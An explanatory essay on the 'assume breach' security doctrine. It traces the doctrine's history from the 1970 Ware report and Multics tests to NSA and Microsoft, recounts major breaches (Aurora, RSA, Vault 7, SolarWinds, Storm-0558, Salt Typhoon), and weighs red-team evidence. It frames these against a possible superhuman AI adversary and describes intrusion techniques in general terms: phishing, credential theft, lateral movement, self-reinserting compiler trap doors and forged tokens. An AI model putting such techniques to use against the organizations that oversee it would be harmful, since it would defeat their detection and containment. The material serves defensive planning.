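# The assume-breach doctrine and what it implies for institutions facing a superhuman adversary

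## What does "assume breach" mean, and where did the idea come from?

"Assume breach" is a planning rule in computer security. An organization that follows it assumes that an attacker is already inside its systems, or soon will be, and prepares to find that attacker, limit the damage and recover. Organizations that use the older approach, perimeter defence, put most of their effort into the boundary between their own network and the outside world. They guard it with firewalls, mail filters and login checks for remote staff, and largely trust whatever gets past them. An organization that assumes breach keeps these defences but doesn't trust something just because it got past them.

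The rule grew out of decades of experience with human attackers, above all advanced persistent threats (APTs), which are skilled, well-funded attackers, usually state services, that pursue a chosen target for months or years. An APT attacking a large company or a government agency is normally still a peer adversary, meaning that its skill and speed are comparable to the defenders'. An AI system that exceeded the best human experts in skill, speed or scale would be a superhuman adversary. Because the rule was made for peer adversaries, it may not give good advice against a superhuman one. That depends on what the rule assumes about how break-ins unfold.

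### An intrusion from start to finish

Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants the drawings of a new pump from a company with 2,000 employees. On day 1, the service emails a fake invoice to one of the company's accountants. The file exploits a zero-day, a software flaw for which the maker has not yet issued a fix, so the company's mail filter has no known attack to match it against. When the accountant opens the invoice, the attacker gains first access, meaning its code is running on one machine inside the perimeter.

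This access is of little use to the attacker by itself, because the accountant can't open the drawings and a restart would end the connection. So the attacker installs a foothold, a small program that starts whenever the computer does and contacts a server abroad every few hours in what looks like ordinary web traffic.

A week later a technician logs in to the accountant's machine to fix a printer problem. The attacker's program copies the technician's credentials (the password, or the digital token that stands in for it) from the machine's memory. The attacker can now log in as the technician without exploiting a software flaw, first to a print server, then to an engineer's workstation, then to the file store where the engineers keep their work. Moving from the first machine or account to others is called lateral movement. On day 60 the attacker reaches the objective and starts copying the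 drawings out in small batches. On day 100 an administrator notices that the technician logged in twice while on holiday. The dwell time, from the start of the intrusion to its discovery, is about 100 days.

Detection and response covers the administrator's discovery and everything the company does next to limit the damage and get the intruder out. If the company just wipes the accountant's machine and resets the technician's password, it has probably failed, because the attacker has had three months to leave footholds elsewhere. Eviction means removing every foothold, so that the attacker must break in again from outside.

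A company that relies on its perimeter has one good chance to stop the attack in this story, when the invoice arrives. An assume-breach planner also looks at the other 99 days and asks why a printer technician's password opened an engineer's workstation. Under least privilege, each person, program or machine gets only the access its task needs, so the technician's stolen account would have given access only to some printers. Zero trust extends this idea to the whole network, with software checking every request against identity, device and policy, regardless of where it comes from. To test these measures, the company can authorize a red team to attack it, or rehearse on a cyber range, a simulated network built for attack and defence tests.

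### The Ware report and the Multics tests

Military computer security began with isolation: lock the machine in a room and control who enters. Time-sharing made this inadequate in the 1960s by letting many people use one computer at once from distant terminals. In October 1967 the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, organized a task force on the problem under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation. *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970) gave designers a "severe obligation" to minimize the damage that a subversive person working inside the organization could do. They were to meet it by isolating each person from every part of the system that person did not need, a principle later named least privilege. Ware also wanted audit records for a security supervisor, and a system that would withhold information from users it could not verify while still serving the rest. The system was to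 deliberately violate its own safeguards at short intervals to test whether they held. Ware also required that a penetration capture only a set share of the system's capability, though this was to stop an attacker from making the machine unavailable in a crisis, not to protect secrets.

In the memorandum accompanying the original printing of the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), Ware reported that existing technology could make a system acceptably resistant to outside attack and internal subversion in a closed environment, with cleared users at guarded terminals on protected lines. It could not do so in an open environment, where secrets did not belong unless their owner could accept a significant risk of accidental disclosure. This approach still relied on a perimeter around people and machines, so it would be a stretch to call it the modern doctrine.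 Few people outside the defence world read any of the report at the time because the Pentagon kept it classified until October 1975.

The Air Force soon had evidence that the confidence about insiders was too high. It wanted people with Secret and Top Secret clearances to share one computer in the Pentagon, and it was considering Multics, a time-sharing system sold by Honeywell and designed from the start with security as a goal. Two Air Force officers, Karger and Schell, attacked the system between March 1972 and June 1973. Their report, *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974), judged Multics significantly better than its contemporaries but described ways through its hardware, software and operating procedures. They had looked for only one weakness in each area, and by their own conservative estimate the work took 257 hours and $1,560 of computer time. They thought a recent computer science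 graduate with nine months' experience of programming Multics would have had the necessary skill.

Their actions once inside bear more directly on assume breach. They took on other users' identities, reset the dates on files that the system's maintainers checked for tampering, and planted trap doors, which are pieces of hidden code that give access to whoever knows a secret key. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) describes one that they placed in the development system at MIT. It was harmless unless one more instruction was changed. Honeywell shipped it to the Pentagon's machine, and nobody noticed it until about a year after the publication of the 1974 report, which had hinted at it. It was discovered during an intensive security audit at General Motors because it returned an odd error. The attackers had first debugged their attacks on a duplicate machine at another site, so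 a monitoring system at MIT would have had only one isolated anomaly to go on before they erased the evidence.

They also worked out how a trap door could survive a complete rebuild, which is close to the worst case for anyone planning to evict an attacker. The attacker hides it in the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code, and the compiler reinserts it whenever the owners recompile the system or the compiler itself. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, later built such a trap door into an early version of Unix and credited the idea to an "unknown Air Force document".

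Karger and Schell wanted the Air Force to get better at keeping intruders out, not learn to live with them. They called for a security kernel, a core that checks every access to data and is small enough to be proved correct. Testing by experts could not substitute for this, because a team of attackers can show that holes exist but not that there are none. Work on a kernel for Multics began, but Air Force Systems Command ordered it to stop in August 1976. By 2002 Karger and Schell were openly scornful of what the industry had bought instead, including intrusion detection that runs on top of an operating system the intruder may control.

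The same evidence supported both building systems that attackers could not enter and planning for what happens after they get in. Vendors said the market would not pay for impenetrable systems, and mainstream products were not built that way. The objection from 1974 still applies, because containment does little if it depends on software the intruder has already subverted.

### From Jericho to the NSA

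The next challenge to perimeter security came from business and had little to do with espionage. The Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security managers and vendors, formed around January 2004, according to the blog post *The Jericho Forum* (2005). Its chairman was David Lacey, director of information security at the Royal Mail, according to iTnews' *Jericho finally sets out vision of open networks*. The forum promoted "de-perimeterisation", which its *Visioning White Paper* (2005) presented as a way of designing security so that organizations could collaborate and trade over open networks. The argument applies even if no attacker has ever got through the perimeter, because if partners work inside the network and employees work outside it, the perimeter no longer separates trusted people from everyone else.

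When the forum closed in October 2013, Dobson and Hietala (2013), of the standards body The Open Group, declared its work complete and called de-perimeterisation an established fact, citing cloud computing and staff who brought their own devices. They were judging their own work, but they were plainly right about how companies worked by then, which is a separate question from whether companies had become any safer.

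Meanwhile, researchers were giving equal weight to resisting attacks and limiting their damage. The National Academies' *Toward a Safer and More Secure Cyberspace* (2007) had a research category for "blocking and limiting the impact of compromise", which covered attack-resistant systems, containment of breaches, backup and recovery, and lockdowns under attack.

Early in 2010, Google disclosed a 2009 break-in. On 16 December 2010, Debora Plunkett stated the idea publicly. She ran the Information Assurance Directorate, the part of the US National Security Agency responsible for protecting national security networks. "There's no such thing as 'secure' any more," she told a forum in a speech that Fox News carried at length. She said the most sophisticated adversaries would go unnoticed, so her agency had to design its systems "on the assumption that adversaries will get in." She added that the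 agency could not trust components that might already have been violated, and she spoke of auditing to hunt for intrusions and of sensors inside the network.

At the same event, Mike McConnell, who had directed the NSA in the 1990s, went further. He said an outside inspection of major computer systems had found that adversaries had penetrated every one of consequence and could take all its information at will. By then McConnell led the intelligence business of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, and he gave no details that anyone could check.

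Security specialists were not much surprised. John Pescatore of the research firm Gartner told eWeek that Plunkett was restating an old NSA position, that the agency did not trust hardware or software it had not built but had to use commercial products anyway. Rash (2010), in *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step*, wrote that her statement "wasn't exactly a revelation" and linked it to that month's scandal over the 250,000 diplomatic cables Chelsea Manning had passed to WikiLeaks. Plunkett declined to discuss the leak, but it is a good example of the problem. Manning was an authorized user whom intrusion monitoring would probably have missed, and the failure was that a soldier at a base in Iraq could read cables about Russia. The Securosis blog post *NSA Assumes Security Is Compromised* approved of the policy but found it daunting to put into practice,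 because with incomplete evidence it is hard to work out how far an intruder has got or to be confident of spotting altered code. Karger and Schell had raised much the same problem 36 years before.

The label caught on quickly. By July 2012, Carr's *Assumption of Breach* (2012) described the phrase as current in government circles and reported that start-ups were basing their entire business on it. In February of that year, Scott Charney, who led Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing group, had called for greater attention to detection and containment (Microsoft, 2012). The shorter form, "assume breach", appears as an operating practice that includes a red team in Microsoft's *Security, Privacy, and Compliance in Windows Azure*, an undated paper that predates the renaming of that cloud service in 2014. Microsoft's *Red Teaming*, published on 11 November 2014, told customers that such practices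 had been in place "for many years". The company has since described separate full-time teams of attackers (red) and defenders (blue), with the red teams attacking the live systems that customers use.

The phrase "assume breach" was in use by 2012, and the main ideas behind it had been in print since 1970. Microsoft was still promoting the approach in 2016, when *Updated Microsoft Cloud Red Team White Paper* (Shinder, 2016) pointed readers to a revised version of the white paper. Glossaries that date the idea to the mid-2010s have mistaken this publicity for its origin.

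### Three claims in one phrase

People who say "assume breach" may mean that a break-in is possible, that it is likely, or that one should design as if it had already happened. The first claim is hard to dispute for any system in use. The second is an empirical claim, and its truth depends on the target and the attacker. The third is advice. Plunkett's speech contains all three, and McConnell's remark is a strong version of the second. Pescatore's gloss is almost entirely advice, which is to assume you will be compromised and then check whether you are.

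The advice can be sound where the prediction is false. Let *p* be the chance of a break-in in a given year, *L* the loss if the intruder can move about freely, *l* the smaller loss if the company contains the intruder, and *C* the yearly cost of being able to do so. Leaving aside any extra dislike of large losses, containment pays when

*p* × (*L* − *l*) > *C*.

If the pump company has a 5% chance of a break-in each year, and a break-in would cost it $200 million without containment and $20 million with it, then containment is worth up to $9 million a year, even though a break-in this year is quite unlikely.

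A second reason to act on the assumption without believing it is that finding no sign of an intruder is only weak evidence that none is there. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an intruder is inside, and a search would find half of all intruders and raise no false alarms. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 5%. If the attacker is skilled enough that the search would find them only one time in ten, it falls to about 9%. Plunkett's remark about adversaries who go unnoticed implies the same thing.

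Assuming breach is no reason to spend less on the perimeter. With containment in place, the expected loss from break-ins is *p* × *l*, so halving the number of successful break-ins halves that loss. A company that neglected its filters because it "assumes breach" would push *p* back up. Microsoft's *Lessons Learned* explicitly says that organizations should keep doing what they have done for decades to keep attackers out, and also treat a breach as present or imminent.

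The inequality can also fail when a break-in is almost certain, if containment barely reduces the loss and *l* is nearly as large as *L*. This happens when the intruder reaches the objective before anyone can react, or controls the tools that defenders use to detect and respond to intrusions. Defenders have usually been able to assume a wide gap between *L* and *l* against human attackers who need weeks to cross a network. A much faster and more skilled attacker could narrow that gap.

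## Which well-defended organizations have been broken into, and how?

Organizations with money, skilled staff and every reason to expect an attack are the hardest test of the claim that a break-in is likely. Google, the security firm RSA, the NSA, the CIA, Microsoft and the largest American telephone companies all fit that description, and each lost something important to an intruder or an insider. Their cases can help show where attackers got in, how long they stayed and who noticed them. They don't show how often strong attackers fail, because these cases are famous for the attackers' success.

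### Google and RSA

In the attack on Google known as Operation Aurora, the attackers chose particular employees and read their posts on social networks. One employee then received an instant message from a trusted contact, with a link to a fake photo site. The site installed malware through a zero-day in Internet Explorer 6, which was then eight years old. The attackers used the employee's credentials to reach other Google servers, gained administrator rights and left back doors. Heather Adkins, Google's information security manager, said in June 2010 that the malware was not particularly sophisticated and that most stages of the attack were very common.

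Google detected the intrusion itself in mid-December 2009. A security product that Adkins declined to name raised the alert, and her team traced the intruders' movements using logs of the internet addresses that Google's machines had looked up. By then the intruders had been inside for months. *Google Attack Performed by 'Amateur' Botnet* (Prince, 2010) reported that researchers at the security firm Damballa had traced the network of hijacked computers behind the attack back to July, when its operators first tested it. Other companies were hit too, and according to the security consultancy NCC Group, those that responded best had been collecting their logs in one place.

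On 12 January 2010, Google disclosed in *A new approach to China* that attackers had stolen its intellectual property and had targeted at least twenty other large companies. Google believed that one of their main goals was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, and that they had failed, getting only account details and subject lines from two accounts. In 2013, current and former US officials said the attackers had also got into a database that Google's post had not mentioned (The Japan Times, 2013). It held years of information about US surveillance targets, including court orders that could have shown China which of its agents American investigators were watching. The officials did not know how much the attackers had learned from it.

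No government has published an inquiry into Aurora. Google later described the attack, in *Meet the hackers keeping you safe online*, as the turning point that led it to spend billions of dollars rebuilding its security. Many of the other victims hadn't thought of themselves as targets for a foreign state, according to Adkins, Huska and Barnason in *Understanding Adversaries*, a chapter of Google's book on building secure systems.

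In March 2011 attackers broke into RSA, a company whose business was security, and stole secret values used by its login product, SecurID. SecurID is a fob that shows a new six-digit number every 60 seconds or so, which the user types in when logging in. The fob computes each number from a secret value called a seed, and the login server keeps a copy of the seed to check the number, so anyone with the seeds can produce the right numbers without a fob. RSA said that the attackers had emailed a spreadsheet about recruitment plans to small groups of employees, that one employee opened it, and that the file exploited a zero-day in Adobe's Flash software.

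RSA's case is more discouraging than Google's because its staff found the intruders while the theft was still going on. Todd Leetham, one of the staff, told the story in WIRED's *The Full Story of the Stunning RSA Hack Can Finally Be Told*. He had been tracking the intruders for three or four days when he caught up with them, "or almost did". The story took a decade to come out because staff had signed ten-year confidentiality agreements, as Ladkin (2021) pointed out in *The RSA Hack, Ten Years On*.

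The thieves wanted RSA's secrets for use elsewhere. Adkins and colleagues describe how the thieves used the stolen seeds to generate login codes for the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, which said it stopped the attack before losing any customer, program or employee data. RSA's parent company spent $66 million in one quarter on replacing fobs and monitoring customers. In the earlier inequality, RSA's *l* was nearly as large as its *L*, because finding the intruder within days made little difference once the seeds had been stolen.

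### The hacking tools of the NSA and the CIA

The two American agencies that break into foreign computers for a living have both lost the tools they do it with.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began posting NSA hacking tools on the internet. The following April it released one that exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many organizations had not installed it, and in May the WannaCry worm used the tool to spread to computers in about 150 countries, including computers in British hospitals. The US government has never publicly explained how the tools got out. The newest files in the first batch dated from 2013, so the theft may have happened up to three years before it became public.

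Much more is known about the CIA's loss, because prosecutors used an internal report as evidence in a trial. Senator Ron Wyden obtained redacted excerpts from the Justice Department, and his office released them with *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*. In March 2017, WikiLeaks announced that it had a collection of CIA hacking tools, which it called Vault 7. The internal report, the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), called this the largest data loss in the agency's history. Its investigators concluded that an employee had copied the material in spring 2016 from the network where the agency's Center for Cyber Intelligence wrote its tools. They estimated the amount at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, and couldn't narrow the range because the network did not monitor what its users did.

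The thief already had access to the network. Users shared administrators' passwords, nothing effective stopped them from plugging in removable drives, and old data stayed available to them indefinitely. The center had not separated most of its sensitive tools from one another, so access to one brought access to others. A folder of finished tools was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to carry away. The task force had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks never got that folder, so even a little separation seems to have protected some material on a badly run network.

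The CIA learned that its hacking tools had been stolen when WikiLeaks announced it, about a year after the theft. The agency's task force admitted that if the thief had been working for a foreign state that kept quiet, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It also found that the agency's hacking center had neglected to prepare for its tools becoming public. In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of the theft.

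The CIA had been given a warning in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor working as a system administrator for the NSA in Hawaii, gave reporters a large collection of secret documents. In *The NSA and Snowden*, Toxen wrote that he may have copied as many as 1.7 million, and argued that the agency could have stopped him with methods it had known about for decades. Some were in a standard the NSA had written 30 years earlier. One method required a second administrator to approve any change before it was made. Toxen estimated that this would take another 1,000 administrators and add about 1% to the payroll, a figure that leaves out the cost of everyone working more slowly.

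He also thought an outside audit would have found the NSA's problems in time, but the CIA's experience makes that harder to believe. The CIA's tool-building network had passed its certification and met every agency requirement at the time. Those requirements didn't include monitoring users, so an auditor checking the network against them could have approved it just before the theft.

### SolarWinds

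SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software lets administrators monitor and configure the machines on their networks. Officers of Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, got into the company's systems and hid a back door in Orion. SolarWinds signed the altered files as genuine and sent them out as ordinary updates in the spring of 2020, and its customers installed them.

According to early press reports summarized in Schneier's *Latest on the SVR's SolarWinds Hack*, about 18,000 government and private networks had received the back door, and the SVR had used it, along with other suppliers' systems, to get into perhaps 250. The White House later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. By either count, the attackers left alone the great majority of the networks they could have entered, which limited the number of people who might notice them.

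In October 2019, the SolarWinds attackers sent customers harmless altered files as a test, and nobody noticed them until December 2020. They ran the operation from servers inside the United States, where the law restricts the NSA's surveillance, and the warning sensors that the NSA and the military's Cyber Command had placed in foreign networks didn't detect it. SolarWinds' customers went about nine months without finding the back door, and the attackers had been in the company's own systems even longer.

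FireEye, a security company that other organizations called in after break-ins, discovered the operation because the SVR had got into its network too. In late 2020 its systems flagged that someone had registered a second phone for logging in to an employee's account. A member of the security team called the employee, who knew nothing about it. FireEye's investigators found that the intruders had stolen the tools its red teams used to test clients. While looking for how the intruders had got in, they took apart the Orion software and found the back door. FireEye announced the theft on 8 December 2020 and the back door five days later.

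FireEye did good detective work to find the back door, starting from a new phone on one account. A busier team might have ignored such a small slip. None of the nine federal agencies had found the back door, though some had far larger budgets than FireEye.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks, told Wyden in 2021 that a firewall blocking outgoing internet connections from Orion servers would have neutralized the malware. CISA had seen victims with such firewalls who suffered no further harm. It added that some agencies might not be able to work under this restriction, and that it would not stop every kind of intrusion.

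President Biden set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, in response to the SolarWinds breach and ordered it to review that breach first. The board instead examined a flaw in widely used software, and it never published a review of SolarWinds.

### The stolen Microsoft key

The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated a 2023 break-in at Microsoft, and its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the most detailed official account of any case here. When somebody logs in to an online mailbox, the provider's identity system issues a token, a short digital pass signed with a secret key. The mail servers accept any token with a valid signature, so anyone who has the key can sign tokens for other people's mailboxes without needing a password.

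In May 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began using a stolen Microsoft key to break into email accounts. The US Cyber Safety Review Board linked the group to the Chinese government. The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, just before the secretary of state was due to visit Beijing.

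The key was seven years old, and Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. But Microsoft replaced the keys for consumer accounts by hand, and that year it stopped replacing them altogether after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no system to warn staff that an old key was still in use. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts such as Hotmail, but the mail servers also accepted it for workplace accounts because of a flaw Microsoft had introduced while combining its lists of keys. With the key and the flaw, Storm-0558 could open essentially any mailbox on Microsoft's Exchange Online service.

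Microsoft doesn't know how the group got the key. It drew up 46 hypotheses, including a corrupt insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption, and nine months later had confirmed none of them. It suspects a connection with an earlier intrusion. After buying Affirmed Networks in 2020, Microsoft gave one of that company's engineers a login to its corporate network without discovering that Storm-0558 had already compromised the engineer's laptop. The group used that access in 2021 to look for documents about how Microsoft manages identities. In September 2023 Microsoft published a theory that the key had leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. It soon realized that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but didn't correct the statement until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

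The State Department discovered the intrusion. It had paid for a premium Microsoft licence that included a log of every time a program opened an item in a mailbox, and its analysts had written their own alert rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual access. They saw anomalies on 15 June 2023, and the rule produced several alerts the next day. The rule had raised false alarms before, and this activity could also have been normal, but the analysts investigated and called Microsoft the same day.

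Few if any of the other victims had the same log. CISA later imitated the attack and concluded that Storm-0558 could not have avoided leaving entries in it, but most victims had not bought the service that would have recorded them. Microsoft notified the Commerce Department a week after the State Department's discovery. It at first dated the theft of Commerce's data to 21 June, but logs later showed that the intruders had been reading the department's mail since 6 June. Microsoft's standard logs went back only 30 days, so the attacks on other victims may have started before the official date of 15 May.

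Microsoft at first wrongly assumed that the attackers had stolen passwords or infected devices, and on its advice Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days needlessly collecting victims' phones and other devices. Microsoft did not realize until 26 June that somebody else was signing tokens with its key. Revoking the key shut off this route and helped investigators identify intruders, since nobody else would try to use the key after that. But Storm-0558 almost immediately began sending phishing messages to get back into the same mailboxes, and some victims mistook Microsoft's warnings for spam and ignored them.

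The Cyber Safety Review Board judged that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Replacing the key on schedule would have made the stolen copy useless. Without the flaw in the mail servers, the key would not have worked against government departments. Checking whether tokens matched the way Microsoft's own systems generated them would probably have exposed the forgeries. The board found that other large cloud companies had such controls, having redesigned their systems after Aurora and the RSA theft. Researchers have linked Storm-0558 to both attacks, so Microsoft was facing a group that had targeted login systems for more than a decade.

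That evidence is strong, but it shows only that Microsoft could have closed this route with measures its competitors already used. It doesn't show that the breach was "preventable" in the broader sense that Microsoft could have kept Storm-0558 out by every route. The group's quick switch to phishing shows that it did not intend to give up. In January 2024, while the board was still at work, Microsoft announced that hackers from a different state's intelligence service, Russia's SVR, had been reading its senior executives' email. They got in by guessing the password of an old test account that lacked a second login check.

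### Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon

In autumn 2024 US officials confirmed that Chinese state hackers, whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into American telephone companies, including AT&T and Verizon. By the end of the year the White House had counted nine companies. The intruders took customers' call records and listened to some calls by people in government and politics. They also copied information about court-ordered surveillance, which Chinese intelligence had also sought in the Aurora attack fifteen years earlier.

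Security agencies from 13 countries described the intruders' methods in August 2025. The intruders, active since at least 2021, had mostly used publicly known flaws in routers and similar equipment, and the agencies had not seen them use a zero-day. At one company, according to the White House, a single administrator's account had access to more than 100,000 routers, contrary to the principle of least privilege.

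The first clues came from outside the telephone companies. CISA's director, Jen Easterly, said in January 2025 that her staff had found the same hackers on federal networks before anyone understood the larger campaign, and that this had helped investigators uncover it. By then, AT&T and Verizon had said their networks were clear. Senator Maria Cantwell was unconvinced and asked them in June 2025 for documents to prove it. The Cyber Safety Review Board had begun an inquiry, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025, before they could report.

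A second Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, targeted electricity, water and transport systems, apparently so it could disrupt them in a future conflict. US agencies reported in February 2024 that it had kept its access to some victims' networks for at least five years. Many of its targets were small and not well defended. The group was in the network of the public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, for more than 300 days, and the utility found out when the FBI called.

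### How the attackers got in, and who noticed

Zero-days played a smaller part in these breaches than one might expect. Attackers used them against Google and RSA, but only after persuading an employee to click a link or open a file. Once inside, they tended to log in as legitimate users, with an employee's credentials at Google, forged tokens at the State Department and administrators' accounts at the telephone companies.

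Some victims couldn't have blocked the attackers' way in themselves. The State Department had no control over how Microsoft protected its keys. SolarWinds' customers received the back door by keeping their software up to date, as security advisers tell everyone to do. Some attackers got in through something old that nobody had removed, such as a key from 2016, a disused test account or an unpatched router.

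These faults were mostly ordinary ones with known remedies, so a more careful organization might have held out, and the review board's comparison of Microsoft with its competitors supports that. But Microsoft and the CIA did not lack money or expertise. Large organizations buy companies, postpone maintenance and tolerate exceptions, and an attacker with years to work needs to find only one serious weakness. It seems safer, at least for an organization of that size, to plan on some such faults remaining.

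Google, RSA and FireEye detected their intruders themselves, though all three had already lost something valuable or were about to. Microsoft and SolarWinds learned of their breaches from customers, and the CIA learned of its breach from WikiLeaks. The State Department detected its intruders because its analysts had spent three years learning to recognize unusual mailbox access. FireEye's detection depended more on chance, since the intruders could have managed without the second phone that exposed them.

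The public record is also biased in a way that more cases of the same kind would not correct. An intrusion becomes public when a defender catches it or when someone publishes the stolen material, as WikiLeaks and the Shadow Brokers did. The record omits spies who go undetected and tell nobody, so the known cases probably make attackers look clumsier than they are.

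## How often do strong attackers succeed against strong defenders?

An attacker's success rate is the number of organizations it broke into divided by the number it tried to break into. News reports and official inquiries reveal only some of the break-ins and very little about the number of attempts. Suppose newspapers report ten break-ins by a foreign intelligence service in one year. Those same reports could fit very different success rates. If the service attacked 12 organizations, it succeeded more than 80% of the time. If it attacked 1,000 and got into only those ten, its success rate was 1%. If it attacked 1,000 and got into those ten plus 800 others that never noticed, its success rate was 81%.

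Failed attacks rarely become public. A company whose mail filter blocks a fake invoice has little reason to announce it, and usually can't tell whether a state or a petty criminal sent it. Firms that investigate break-ins can't count failed attacks either, because clients call them after an intruder has got in. Mandiant, one of the best known of these firms, publishes yearly figures on how long intruders stayed in its clients' networks, but even many more such cases wouldn't show how many organizations kept their attackers out.

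Red-team tests avoid this problem because whoever orders a test knows an attack took place and can find out how it ended. But red teams are usually weaker than a state's hackers, and the owners of the results decide which ones to publish. A test is also more informative when the attackers win. If two people with free tools can take over a system in a day, a state service presumably could too, but if they fail, a state service might still succeed with another two years.

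### Weapon systems

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's reports on tests of selected weapon systems between 2012 and 2017. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (GAO, 2018) concluded that nearly all the major weapons programmes tested in those years had flaws that could compromise their missions. GAO didn't publish the number of tests or name the systems, so "nearly all" is the closest the report comes to a success rate.

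One team of two people got into a weapon system in an hour and had full control within a day. Another guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A third displayed a message on the system's screens telling operators to insert two quarters to continue. Several teams looked up default passwords on the internet that nobody had changed when installing the software.

The operators often didn't know they were under attack. One test team worked for several weeks without anyone noticing, and another went undetected even though it was being noisy on purpose. On one system, the intrusion alarm detected the testers, but it was always red and the operators had learned to ignore it. When testers forced another system to reboot to imitate an attack, the operators didn't suspect anything because the system often crashed for no apparent reason.

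These attackers were much weaker than a state. Most tests lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system. The testers mostly used basic or moderately advanced methods, and some routes were off limits. One weapon system ran partly on its contractor's corporate network, which the testers were not allowed to attack.

Some programme officials made the opposite complaint, that the testers had more information and access than a real attacker would. Testers and NSA officials replied that real attackers don't have a tester's limits on time and money, and that the extra help made the test more like an attack by a capable adversary. Their reply is fair, since a state can spend years stealing design documents, but the extra help changes what the test measures. A team that starts with an account on the system can show how far an intruder would get and whether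 anyone would notice, but not how hard it would have been to get the account. The difference mattered for at least one weapon system, which satisfactorily kept out remote attackers but not insiders or people without a login who could physically reach the equipment, such as visitors touring a ship.

The Pentagon's weapons programmes were not strong defenders, despite its wealth. Officials told GAO that the department had had cybersecurity policies for decades but had applied them to weapons only in the past few years. The systems were also still in development, so their makers could fix some flaws before deployment. GAO's finding is therefore mostly about moderate attackers facing weak defences, and is less informative about strong attackers facing strong defenders.

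### The Pentagon's later tests

More recent results come from the Pentagon's test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). It supported more than 70 cyber assessments in the year to September 2025, many of them during military exercises. According to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), red teams are finding it harder to get into military networks and stay there. Navy ships also reported more of the red teams' attacks than before, which the office credited to specialist cyber defenders on board and the response plans those defenders had handed out.

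The same report also covers whether military systems can survive physical attack, jamming and hacking, though most of the failures were due mainly to cyber weaknesses. DOT&E judged six of 12 systems survivable, two partly survivable and four not survivable. Over the previous nine years, it had judged 40 of 132 survivable (30%). The latest result may be an improvement, but 12 systems are too few to be sure. If the true share had stayed at 30%, a group of 12 would still include six or more survivable systems about one time in eight.

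*DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture* (Edwards, 2019) reported that DOT&E had already found in fiscal 2018 that entry was getting harder, though it estimated that defences were not improving faster than the abilities of potential adversaries. A year later, DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* described a widening gap between the Pentagon's red teams and the states they were meant to imitate. Its fiscal 2022 report said that years of its work had borne out the assumption that adversaries had breached the department's networks. The following year, DOT&E reported that relatively simple attacks by radio had disrupted critical missions.

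These statements are compatible. A red team can find each year's break-ins harder than the last and still usually get in. Without counts, readers can't tell whether its success rate has fallen from 95% to 90% or to 50%. The widening gap between red teams and real attackers, which the office described in 2019, makes the trend even harder to interpret, because red teams that fall behind will find networks harder to enter even when a state does not. In its latest report, DOT&E was still asking for more resources for the red teams.

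The exercises also have rules that a real enemy would ignore. Commanders want their troops to finish the training, so they allow the red teams only controlled, low-impact effects. DOT&E has partly lifted the restriction on physical entry. In fiscal 2025 it sent teams to test building security nine times, and at several sites they found weaknesses that would have let an intruder onto the networks from inside. A test limited to attacks over the internet would have missed these weaknesses.

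### CISA's red teams

CISA has published much more detailed accounts of individual tests. The organization described by CISA (2023) probably comes closest to a strong defender. It ran critical infrastructure at sites across the United States, regularly paid for tests of its defences and spent money fixing the weaknesses these revealed. In 2022 it asked CISA to attack it over three months.

CISA's team looked at more than three million of the organization's internet addresses and found nothing easy to exploit, so it targeted the staff. It wrote tailored emails to seven employees, built a rapport with some of them and invited them to an online meeting. Two followed the link and ran the team's file. The team then found that some ordinary employees had administrator rights on an important server. It sent those employees a second round of emails, which deceived one of them.

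The team moved from that employee's computer to the server, and from there to the domain controller, which checks logins across a Windows network. There it stole the secret that the network used to sign its login passes and could then forge passes for other users. The organization hadn't changed that secret in more than ten years, much as Microsoft had failed to retire its old signing key.

This test also shows how much a success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. In the first round, the team wrote to seven people, and two of them let it in. Counted by organization, the team made one attempt and succeeded. The rate per organization matters more to a patient attacker, who can keep writing to new employees until somebody clicks.

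The team was supposed to reach two sensitive business systems but reached neither. A request for a second login code stopped it at one, and it ran out of time at the other before it could complete a plan that CISA thought would probably have worked. Nobody had caught the team by then, so it tried to attract attention with 13 conspicuous actions, including sending a gigabyte of fake sensitive data out of the network and creating an account with full control of the domain. Ten drew no response. In the other three cases, antivirus software deleted a well-known malicious file, defenders cut off a computer that was collecting information about the whole network, and four employees reported a fake ransomware attack.

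CISA's next published test, in 2023, targeted a large federal agency, and this time the agency's security staff had no warning. The team got in through a web server with a known flaw that the agency had left unpatched for three months. It took over that part of the network but couldn't find credentials for the Windows part, so it got in there separately with phishing emails. It found a list of passwords that a former employee had left on an open file share. Two of the accounts had wide administrator rights, and nobody had changed their passwords in more than eight years. The team eventually controlled the agency's whole Windows network and used its connections to get into other federal organizations.

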